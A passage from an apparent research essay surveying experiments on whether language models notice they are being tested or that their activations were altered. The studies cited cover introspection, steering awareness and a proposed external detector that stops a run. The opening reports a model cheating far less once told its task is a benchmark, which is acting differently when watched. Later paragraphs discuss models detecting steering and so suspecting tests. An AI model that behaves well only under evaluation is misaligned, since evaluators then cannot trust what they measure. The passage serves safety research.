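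A small outside experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, so peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the experiment needs no access to activations, and every state it produces comes from a real prompt.

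### Whether a model notices the change

A model could also act as its own safety mechanism by detecting that somebody has altered its activations. The eight models Ferrara tested reported such changes no better than chance, but other experiments have had more success.

In Anthropic's introspection work, the researcher adds a vector that represents a concept and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's production models almost never claimed to detect one when there was none. Models that had only learned to predict text often raised false alarms, and none detected injected thoughts at a rate above their false-alarm rate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment on Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. At the layer and strength that worked best, the model detected 242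 of the concepts in at least 32% of trials, and the other 258 less often. An attacker would not choose the layer that made detection easiest, and a hardware fault would not necessarily occur there.

Models often detect that something has changed but name the wrong concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that they were especially likely to guess "apple". A safety mechanism could tolerate this error, because the limiter's lamp doesn't have to indicate which bit flipped. False alarms matter more. The study found none in 30 unaltered trials of one model and 50 of another, but 30 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. The altered models were also asked a nonsense question, whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At some layers their answers suggested a general tendency to say yes, though these false claims didn't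 follow the same pattern as the detections.

Detection also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by first showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. That increase is small in an experiment where half the runs might contain an injection, but it would add 6,000 false alarms to a million ordinary runs, probably with no real injections to find. The model's middle layers also contained clear signs of the injection that faded towards the final layers, so its output could deny an injection even when the middle layers contained information about it.

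Training helps much more. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to notice injected vectors. Tested only on concepts it hadn't seen in training, the best model detected 95.5% of the vectors, named 71.2% correctly, and raised no false alarms on unaltered inputs. But the trained models were consistently easier to steer than the originals. A safety mechanism has to detect a fault and change what the system does next, and these models had learned only to detect it.

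The result also makes it harder to use steering to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, because if the model can notice changes to its activations, it has a new reason to suspect a test. Fonseca Rivera concludes that evaluators shouldn't assume models can't detect steering.

A separate detector, such as the simple classifier that Ferrara used to read the activations, would be a better choice for an actual protection. A developer could connect it to software that stops the run before the next action, then alter the activations and check that the run stops in time.
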